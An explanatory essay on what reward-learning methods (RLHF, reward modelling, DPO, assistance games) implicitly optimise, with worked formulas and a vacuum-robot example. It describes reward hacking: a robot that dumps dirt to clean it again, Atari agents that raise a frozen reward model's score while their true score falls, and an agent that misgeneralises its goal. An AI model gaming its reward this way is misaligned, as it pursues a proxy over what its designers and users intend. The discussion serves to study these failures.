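# Which objectives reward-learning methods implicitly optimise

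## Reward functions, learned rewards and the three methods

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their words and actions. It produces a numerical score for outcomes, and engineers then train an AI system to score highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn language models that only continue text into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two related methods come from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Reward modelling is a general two-stage method that researchers at DeepMind set out in 2018. Assistance games, which a group at Berkeley introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treat the person and the machine as two players with a shared goal.

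Each method replaces a goal that somebody wrote down with one estimated from people. The training procedure can then maximise a different objective from the one its designers intended. This objective depends on seemingly minor details: when the annotators (the people who judge outputs for training) give their labels, how many annotators' labels are pooled, how many future steps count, and what the method assumes about the person giving feedback.

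### A vacuum robot as a Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a vacuum robot might work in a room with two *states*, dirty and clean. At each step the robot takes one of three *actions*: clean, wait, or dump its dust bag on the floor. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. In this example, cleaning leaves the floor clean, dumping leaves it dirty, and waiting changes nothing. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

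Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write the whole thing as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R\rangle$ of states, actions, transitions and rewards. The goal is a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected sum

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of future steps whose reward counts.

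A poorly chosen $R$ can reward the wrong behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook warning about this robot: if it earns reward for the act of cleaning up dirt, the best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, forever. Suppose the floor starts dirty, $H = 4$, and the robot earns 1 point each time it picks up dirt. A tidy robot that cleans once and then waits collects 1 point, while a robot that alternates between cleaning and dumping collects 2. If the robot instead earns 1 point for each step that ends with a clean floor, the tidy robot collects 4 and the dumping robot 2.

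Whether dumping earns more also depends on the horizon. Under the first rule, both robots collect 1 point when $H = 2$, and dumping earns more only from $H = 3$ onwards. Many definitions add a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the second pick-up, two steps after the first, is worth 0.81. At $\gamma = 0$, only the present step counts, so dumping again has no advantage.

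### Why people learn rewards instead of writing them

Fixing the vacuum robot took a one-line change, but rewards for most tasks are harder to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows which function. Rough approximations tend to fail in the same way as the vacuum robot's reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. The difficulty is even clearer with language. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, a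 question with no correct answer to check against.

One way round this is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which involves watching somebody do the task well and inferring the reward that would explain their behaviour. It needs a person who can do the task, but Christiano and colleagues wanted to cover tasks where people can only recognise good behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues add that demonstrations don't in general determine a single reward, and that people often behave differently from how they want a machine to behave.

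In language-model training for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, *verifiable rewards* have largely replaced learned ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends verifiable rewards wherever a task allows them, because a learned reward is an approximation with flaws the policy can exploit. It reserves learned rewards for tasks such as open-ended helpfulness. Rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer, fall between the two. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports from developers that use rubric-guided, generative and programmatic signals in large-scale training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that knowing whether an answer is correct still doesn't settle what to reward or by how much, since developers may also care about style, consistency or length.

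### Reward modelling and the Bradley-Terry formula

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) splits the problem into learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns from a user's feedback to predict how good the user would find an outcome. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise the reward model's output, ideally while the user continues to give feedback. The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues consider only one agent and one user, and deliberately set aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them.

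Christiano and colleagues had built a working prototype a year earlier. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. Three processes ran at the same time: the policy produced behaviour, people compared clips of it, and the reward model updated to fit the comparisons. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function.

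To turn comparisons into numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the total rewards of two options, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

With $r(A) = 2$ and $r(B) = 1$, this gives $e^2/(e^2+e) \approx 0.73$. A gap of 3 points gives 0.95. Training applies the formula in reverse. If annotators pick $A$ over $B$ in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best fit puts $A$ about 1 point above $B$. With many overlapping comparisons, an optimiser adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the choices people made.

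The formula is a *user model*, an assumption about how a person's feedback depends on what they want. It is a case of Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it by assuming that the person senses each option's reward plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution and picks whichever seems larger. People make more mistakes than this model predicts, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 above to about 0.71 and stops any prediction from exceeding 0.95.

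The formula depends only on differences in reward. Rewards of 102 and 101 explain the same choices as 2 and 1, so comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward. This is often harmless, but it matters when an agent can end an episode early, because adding a constant to the reward at every step changes whether continuing is worthwhile. If every step has a negative reward, the best policy may be to end the episode immediately.

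### RLHF on language models

Kaufmann and colleagues note that the 2017 paper that is now a standard citation for RLHF used the term "preference-based reinforcement learning", and that the name "RLHF" spread later with work on language models. In the pipeline that Zeng and colleagues teach in their October 2026 tutorial, a language model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or by a stronger model (supervised fine-tuning). Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model is fitted to those comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The basic reward model scores a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, so writing the answer counts as a single action and the horizon is one step.

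The last stage doesn't maximise the score alone. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from it, and is the average of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over answers drawn from the new model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 use this penalty. Without a restraint like this, training can push a model into repeated text, sudden changes of language or nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

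This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation takes a few lines. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. The reward fits inside the logarithm, which becomes $\log\big(\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{r/\beta})\big)$. Scaling the denominator by $1/Z(x)$ makes it a proper probability distribution, namely $\pi^*$, and what remains is the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$ minus $\log Z(x)$, which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself.

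Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a short one with reward 0 and a fuller one with reward 1. The table gives the probability of the fuller answer under the best policy.

| Starting model's probability of the fuller answer | $\beta$ | Best policy's probability of the fuller answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9998 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |

In the first row, the policy that maximises the objective still gives the worse answer most of the time, so even perfect training would produce this result. The first and last rows have the same reward model and $\beta$, but their optimal policies are far apart because the starting models differ.

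Expanding the KL term shows why. For each prompt the objective equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big] + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its answers. So the starting model acts as a second reward function, with weight $\beta$, that pays for text it already found likely. An answer to which the starting model gives zero probability stays at zero however much the annotators would have loved it. The reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, Lambert reports, though it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Its habits come from the text of its first training and from the people who wrote the example answers. Through the penalty, those writers have a say in what RLHF optimises, next to the annotators who compared answers.

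Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, regard this as a virtue. They treat the starting model as a prior belief about what good text looks like, the reward as evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the updated belief. The algebra holds whether or not one accepts this interpretation. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, or spreads it over several if they tie. That would happen even if the reward model captured people's preferences perfectly, so the collapse is a separate problem from having the wrong reward. They also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for language models, though they admit that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities of real training runs.

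Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which solves the closed form for $r$ and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and depends heavily on the reference model. With ideal data, DPO has the same optimum as the two-stage version.

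### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began with the objection that inverse reinforcement learning can lead a robot to adopt a person's desires as its own. A robot that observes a person every morning may correctly infer that the person wants coffee, but it should try to get coffee for the person, not for itself. The researchers also objected to the assumption that the person acts alone while the robot watches, since people who know that a robot is learning from them will explain and demonstrate.

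An assistance game includes both in the formal problem. It has states, transitions and a discount factor like an MDP, but two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the robot. The reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ depends on a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human wants. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human observes its value, which stays fixed throughout. At each step both players observe the state, act, and see what the other did, and they share the same reward. An optimal solution is a pair of policies, one per player, that maximises the expected discounted sum of this reward; finding such a pair is a separate problem.

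In their example, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.5$, the mixed batch is worth 50 and 90 of either kind are worth 45. If $\theta = 0.8$, 90 paperclips are worth 72 and the mixed batch is still worth 50. The robot doesn't know $\theta$, so although the human's two items add little value themselves, the robot can learn a good deal about $\theta$ from them.

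Christiano and colleagues described their method as an instance of an assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. Reward modelling does resemble an assistance game, but the two differ in what counts as a solution. In reward modelling, the solution is the best policy for the machine, and the person's feedback is treated as data. In an assistance game, the human chooses whether to give feedback, and the objective covers that choice too.

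### Intended, trained and pursued objectives

The *implicit objective* of a training procedure is the quantity that its best possible policy maximises under stated assumptions, whether or not the designers wrote it down. The assumptions must specify who gives the feedback, how the feedback depends on what they want, how much there is, and how well the optimiser works. If $\Pi^*$ is the set of best policies under those assumptions, then $J$ is an implicit objective when $\Pi^* = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi)$. Two quantities with the same best policies count as the same objective, so $J$ and $2J$ are equivalent. Carroll and colleagues used this idea to ask which of a person's changing evaluations a method optimises when its designers treated preferences as fixed.

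The vacuum robot example shows how reward learning can produce an objective that nobody wrote. Annotators compare clips that are one step long. They prefer a robot picking up dirt to one idling on a clean floor 73 times in 100, and they prefer idling to dumping dirt 62 times in 100. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these preferences gives rewards of about 1 for picking up, 0 for idling and −0.5 for dumping. Over three steps from a dirty floor, cleaning once and then idling earns 1, while cleaning, dumping and cleaning again earns 1.5. The optimal policy therefore dumps dirt, even though the annotators disliked dumping and their labels reflected this.

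Discussions of alignment often run together three different things here:

- the *intended* objective, which is what the designers want;
- the *trained* objective, which is what the optimum of the training procedure maximises;
- the *pursued* objective, which is what the finished model goes after when it acts.

A trained objective's failure to capture the intended one is usually called goal misspecification. Leike and colleagues reproduce a clear case from Atari games, in which experimenters froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score for the agent kept rising while the agent's true game score fell sharply.

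An agent can learn to pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on, even when the reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned positive reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and negative reward for mistakes. During training it had an expert partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following skilfully and accumulated negative reward that it could observe at every step. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learns to run to the end of the level because the two goals coincided in training.

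The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a trained agent will not come to value reward chiefly for its own sake, because reward acts on the network during training and strengthens whatever computation led to it. This claim about trained models is compatible with saying that training selects for policies with high reward, which is all that an implicit objective describes.

An older DeepMind scheme, as Analytics India Magazine reported it, similarly distinguishes an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour). The design specification is close to the trained objective but not identical to it. The dumping robot's design specification, for example, was only to fit a reward function to the comparisons and then maximise it.

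The question of what reward-learning methods implicitly optimise is about the trained objective. One can derive this objective from a method's assumptions, as with $\pi^*$ above, without training a model. Finding out what a particular network pursues requires experiments on that network.

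## One model of human choice behind every kind of feedback

An owner can correct a robot by comparing two clips of its behaviour or by hitting the off button. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models both of these seemingly different signals as a person picking one option from a set, with options that lead to higher reward more likely to be picked. If all feedback consists of roughly rational choices, a single procedure can infer a reward function from any of it. This is the first argument for seeing reward modelling, RLHF and assistance games as one family.

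### Options, groundings and the Boltzmann formula

The procedure starts with the *option set* $\mathcal{C}$, which contains everything the person could have chosen. An annotator who compares two clips sees the whole set on the screen. The set can also be implicit. When someone presses an off button, for example, the set includes leaving it alone, even though nobody listed that option.

The *grounding function* $\psi$ maps each option to a *trajectory*, which is a sequence of states and actions, or to a probability distribution over trajectories. This mapping is needed because a reward function scores what a robot does, so it has no score for a button press or a spoken instruction to stay off the water. For the instruction about water, Jeon and colleagues use a uniform distribution over all the trajectories that obey it.

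Boltzmann rationality then gives the probability that a person with reward function $r$ chooses option $c$:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\kappa\, r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

Here $r(\psi(c))$ is the total reward of the trajectory, or its average if $\psi$ gives a distribution. The rationality coefficient $\kappa$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The choice is random when $\kappa = 0$, and the person almost always picks the best option when $\kappa$ is large. With two clips and $\kappa = 1$, the model becomes the Bradley-Terry formula.

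Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough. If a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average, many probability distributions could describe them. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of these, so it adds no further assumptions about how the person errs. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller $\kappa$. The derivation makes the formula a sensible default when we know only the average size of people's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that real mistakes follow this pattern.

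The last step is Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r)\,P(r).$$

A candidate reward function gains probability if it made the observed choice more likely than the other candidates did. Computing these probabilities for every possible reward function is usually infeasible, so many methods keep only the one that best fits the observed choices. RLHF does this when it trains a reward model.

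### Four kinds of feedback about one robot

Suppose a vacuum robot has to return to its dock and a rug lies in the way. It can drive across the rug, drive around it, or stop. The two candidate reward functions each have a prior probability of 50%, and $\kappa = 1$. The *speed* reward gives 3 points for driving across, 2 for driving around and 0 for stopping. The *rug-care* reward is the same except that driving across scores −1.

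If the person compares clips and prefers driving around, that choice has probability $e^2/(e^2+e^3) \approx 0.27$ under *speed* and $e^2/(e^2+e^{-1}) \approx 0.95$ under *rug care*. The updated probability of *rug care* is therefore $0.95/(0.95+0.27) \approx 0.78$. The table shows the same calculation for three other kinds of feedback.

| What the person does | Options | What the options ground to | Probability under *speed* | Probability under *rug care* | Updated belief in *rug care* |
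|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the clip of driving around | The two clips | The behaviour in each clip | 0.27 | 0.95 | 78% |
| Demonstrates by steering the robot around | Every path the person could steer (here, all three) | The path itself | 0.26 | 0.84 | 76% |
| Presses off as the robot heads for the rug | Press, or do nothing | Stopping, or driving across | 0.05 | 0.73 | 94% |
| Writes a reward for speed alone and tests it in a room with no rug | A reward for speed alone, or one that also penalises rugs | The behaviour each reward produces in the test room | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

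Pressing the off button is the most informative feedback here because an owner who cared only about speed would rarely give up 3 points. How informative it is depends on $\kappa$. For a much less reliable owner, with $\kappa = 0.1$, the same press would raise the belief only to 55%.

The robot learns nothing about rugs from the hand-written reward, because both rewards the designer considered produce the same behaviour in the test room, and so the designer had no reason to prefer either. A robot that took the written reward literally would conclude that rugs don't matter. Jeon and colleagues call such a reward a *proxy* and, following earlier work, treat it as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it.

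The formula also combines different kinds of feedback. If the choices are independent once the reward function is fixed, their probabilities multiply. The comparison favours *rug care* by odds of about 3.5 to 1, and the off button favours it by about 15 to 1, so together they give odds of 55 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

Independence fails when the person can choose which kind of feedback to give. Suppose the owner could also have taken the controls and steered the robot around the rug. The option set for the button press then has three members, and pressing off raises the belief in *rug care* to 76% instead of 94%. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback a *meta-choice*. They tested whether modelling it helps, using a simulated robot near lava and a simulated person who could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. A learner that accounted for the unused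 alternative ruled out more reward functions than one that ignored it. The benefit disappeared when the person chose between the two at random, and a learner that wrongly assumed a deliberate choice did worse.

### Direct preference optimisation as the same choice model

RLHF on language models fits this scheme easily: the options are two answers to a prompt, and each answer grounds to itself. DPO seems harder to place because it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it by taking the formula for the best policy under RLHF's KL-regularised objective and solving for the reward:

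$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical. But $\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. What remains is a prediction of the annotators' choices that depends only on the policy and the reference model. DPO trains the policy to make this prediction fit, by minimising

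$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is ordinary classification on a fixed set of comparisons, with no sampling from the model during training.

In the earlier example of a prompt with a short answer and a fuller one, the starting model gives the fuller answer a probability of 0.2, and $\beta = 1$. If annotators prefer the fuller answer 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the large bracket equals 1. The odds of the fuller answer then rise by a factor of $e$, from 0.25 to 0.68, which gives it a probability of 0.40, the same as under RLHF's best policy.

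Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality when the policy can be any probability distribution over answers, because every reward function that fits the comparisons has an equivalent of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt. Such a term doesn't affect the best policy, but it makes scores for different prompts incomparable. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, we can't tell from the scores which answer people liked more.

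### When DPO and RLHF come apart

Real language models can't represent every distribution over answers, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and RLHF share a solution if their reward models and policies can express the same set of reward functions, the optimiser is exact, and the network can represent the best policy.

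*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of what happens otherwise. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can raise the first answer above the third only by lowering the second, which is the best. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, with all three equally likely, and nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third.

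DPO fits those comparisons by increasing $\theta$. With $\beta = 10$, it ends near $\theta = 0.1$, and the average true reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. RLHF with a correct reward model and the same policy would move to about $\theta = -0.05$ and raise the average to 2.02. DPO fails here even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO generally finds the closest reward function its policy can express, where closeness depends on how often annotators compared each pair, so DPO's objective depends partly on which pairs the developer chooses.

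*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that RLHF does better than DPO when the reward model is adequate but the policy is too limited, and worse when the policy is adequate but the reward model is too limited.

Another difference arises when labels are few. Datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, so the preferred answer has won every recorded comparison. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 1 only when the gap in reward is infinite, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that the policy then overfits however large $\beta$ is. In practice, a separate reward model reduces this overfitting because it doesn't fit the labels perfectly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports an argument by Azar and colleagues that DPO, which has no separate reward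 model, loses this protection.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability that an answer beats one from a fixed rival policy, minus a KL penalty. Increasing the chance of winning from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.04 to the IPO objective but about 1.65 points to the Bradley-Terry reward that RLHF maximises. RLHF therefore puts much more weight on making near-certain wins more certain.

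Experiments don't settle how much these differences matter. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge summaries of Reddit posts against summaries written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and RLHF's 57%. Swamy and colleagues cite later results from academia and industry that consistently favour two-stage methods that sample new answers during training. This is puzzling, since a reward model can't contain more information than the comparisons it learned from. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations and found most support for the idea that judging answers is often simpler than writing them. A reward model is then easier to learn than a policy, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward. If so, the two methods could have the same optimum and still produce different models, because one gets closer to it.

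Raheja and Pochhi write that methods that learn from a fixed dataset need comparisons covering whatever any policy might generate, whereas reinforcement learning needs coverage only of what the best policy would generate.

### Rewards that unlimited data cannot tell apart

Even when the choice model is exactly right, feedback usually leaves more than one reward function possible. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which ones remain for each kind of feedback. They represent a source of feedback as a function $f$ from reward functions to data. If $R^*$ is the true reward, even unlimited data reveals only $f(R^*)$, so every $R$ with $f(R) = f(R^*)$ remains possible. This ambiguity, called *partial identifiability*, does no harm if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same result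 in the task at hand, such as the same best policy.

*Potential shaping* is a change to the reward that often goes undetected. It gives each state $s$ a credit $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In the discounted sum of these terms along an infinite trajectory, all the credits cancel except the starting state's. All trajectories from the same start gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking and the best policy don't change.

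Demonstrations and comparisons also differ in what they can reveal when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose scrubbing a floor leaves it spotless half the time and scratched half the time. One reward function gives 2 points for a spotless floor and 0 for a scratched one, and another reverses these numbers. Scrubbing is worth 1 point on average under both, so a demonstrator would scrub equally often under either. No number of demonstrations can distinguish the two reward functions, but annotators comparing clips of the two outcomes would distinguish them easily.

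| Unlimited feedback of this kind | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal credit for all starting states, and rewards in unreachable situations |
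| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of clips of every length | Only the rewards for steps that cannot happen |

The last row requires clips of unequal length, because comparisons between equally long clips leave the overall level of reward open.

Annotators who make mistakes can reveal more about their preferences than annotators who don't. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3 points to one person and 0, 1 and 1.5 to another. If both were perfectly consistent, they would rank the outcomes identically. If both were Boltzmann-noisy, the first would prefer the best outcome to the middle one 88% of the time and the second 62%, and a learner could infer the gaps in value from these frequencies. The gaps matter when outcomes are uncertain. The first person should choose a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes over a guaranteed middle outcome, because the toss is worth 1.5 points on average.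 The second should not, because it is worth only 0.75. As Skalse and colleagues stress, this advantage depends on the noise having exactly the Boltzmann form and on seeing each pair many times.

In a fixed environment, most kinds of feedback narrow the possible reward functions to ones with the same best policies. In a new environment, those reward functions can have different best policies. If the scrubbing robot moves to a house where scrubbing always scratches the floor, one of its two possible reward functions gives 0 for scrubbing and the other gives 2. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result for feedback that does not determine how an action's reward is divided among its outcomes. Whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function consistent with the feedback gives those averages.

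Using more kinds of feedback can help narrow down the reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes each piece of feedback as a set of possible rewards, so combining feedback leaves only the rewards in every set. This helps only if the sets differ, and Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback leave similar ambiguity about the reward within one environment. They suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

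### Whether a shared formula means a shared objective

The flexibility of reward-rational choice is also a reason to be suspicious of it. If people choose every option in a set with some nonzero frequency, we can ground each option to its own trajectory, make that trajectory's reward the logarithm of the option's frequency, and set $\kappa = 1$. The Boltzmann formula then reproduces the frequencies exactly, so no such pattern of choices within a single option set could count against the model.

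The model becomes testable when the same trajectories appear in several option sets. Suppose annotators prefer $A$ to $B$ 73% of the time and $B$ to $C$ 73% of the time. The model then puts each reward gap at about 1 point, so $A$ must be 2 points above $C$, and annotators should prefer it 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 73% of the time, no reward function fits all three rates, even though the ranking is consistent. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting reward function predicts about 66% for each of the first two pairs and 80% for $A$ against $C$, instead of the observed 73% for each.

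*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula can fit a set of preferences if and only if, for every three answers $A$, $B$ and $C$, the log-odds of preferring $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$ sum to zero. When this condition fails, a larger network doesn't remove the error. So the claim that people choose in this way can be tested, but only after somebody has fixed the options and the grounding.

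Fitting a kind of feedback into this model takes judgement. Jeon and colleagues recast an earlier method that infers preferences from the state in which a robot finds a room. An untouched carpet, for example, suggests that people have avoided walking on it. The original method added up the probabilities of all the past events that could have led to that state. The recast version instead averages the rewards of those events inside the exponential, which can give different answers. Even the off button can be modelled in more than one way. *MAVRL* (2026) simulates a person whose chance of stopping the robot depends on its accumulated regret, meaning how far its behaviour has fallen short of the best possible.

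*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that the formula often can't be applied directly in practice, because demonstrations and several other kinds of feedback need a very large or even infinite option set. Zeng and colleagues list as a limitation the assumption that the learner knows all the available options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) reports that the harm from having the wrong set ranges from severe to none on average.

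Jeon and colleagues claim that their recipe is useful, but accept that some kinds of feedback won't fit it. Their main argument for it is that it produces a model for feedback that nobody has modelled before. For example, if a person picks the best ten seconds of a long clip, the options are all the ten-second segments and each grounds to itself, so the formula applies directly.

A common model of human choice can also correct a naive reading of feedback. Studies of people training robots find that people reward or punish a robot according to whether it did better or worse than they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat "punish" as a choice of the behaviour the person expected, instead of as a reward of −1. A common model also lets a learner choose which kind of feedback to request. In their simulated grid worlds, the learner gained most from demonstrations at first, and comparisons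 were better for later refinement. The simulated people followed the assumed model closely, so the experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold.

Other researchers have continued to use this model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) represents six kinds of feedback as option sets and groundings, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the Boltzmann formula to demonstrations, comparisons and the off button.

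The designer still has to decide what the trained system should maximise, because Bayes' rule only gives a probability for each reward function. Suppose the vacuum robot starts with a 60% belief in *speed*, and its only feedback is the hand-written reward from the room without a rug, which leaves that belief unchanged. When it meets a rug, a robot that maximises the most probable reward function drives across, because *speed* gives 3 points for that and 2 for driving around. A robot that maximises average reward over both candidates drives around, because driving across is worth only $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 1 = 1.4$ points on average. The two robots use the same options, grounding and model of the person, but they have different objectives.

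## What assistance games add to learning a reward first and acting on it later

The vacuum robot that is unsure about the rug could also message its owner before choosing a route. If the owner wants speed, which has a 60% probability, the robot would drive across for 3 points, and if the owner wants to protect the rug, it would drive around for 2 points. The expected score is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 2 = 2.6$ points. Driving around without asking scores 2, so asking is better if the message's burden on the owner is less than 0.6 points.

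A method that first learns a reward function and then maximises it cannot include this calculation, because the learning is over by the time the robot acts. In an assistance game, the robot can learn and act in any order, so the two-stage method is a special case. This is the second argument for treating reward learning and assistance games as one family. Rohin Shah and colleagues made both points in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Shah explained them in an interview with Chauhan on the podcast TalkRL.

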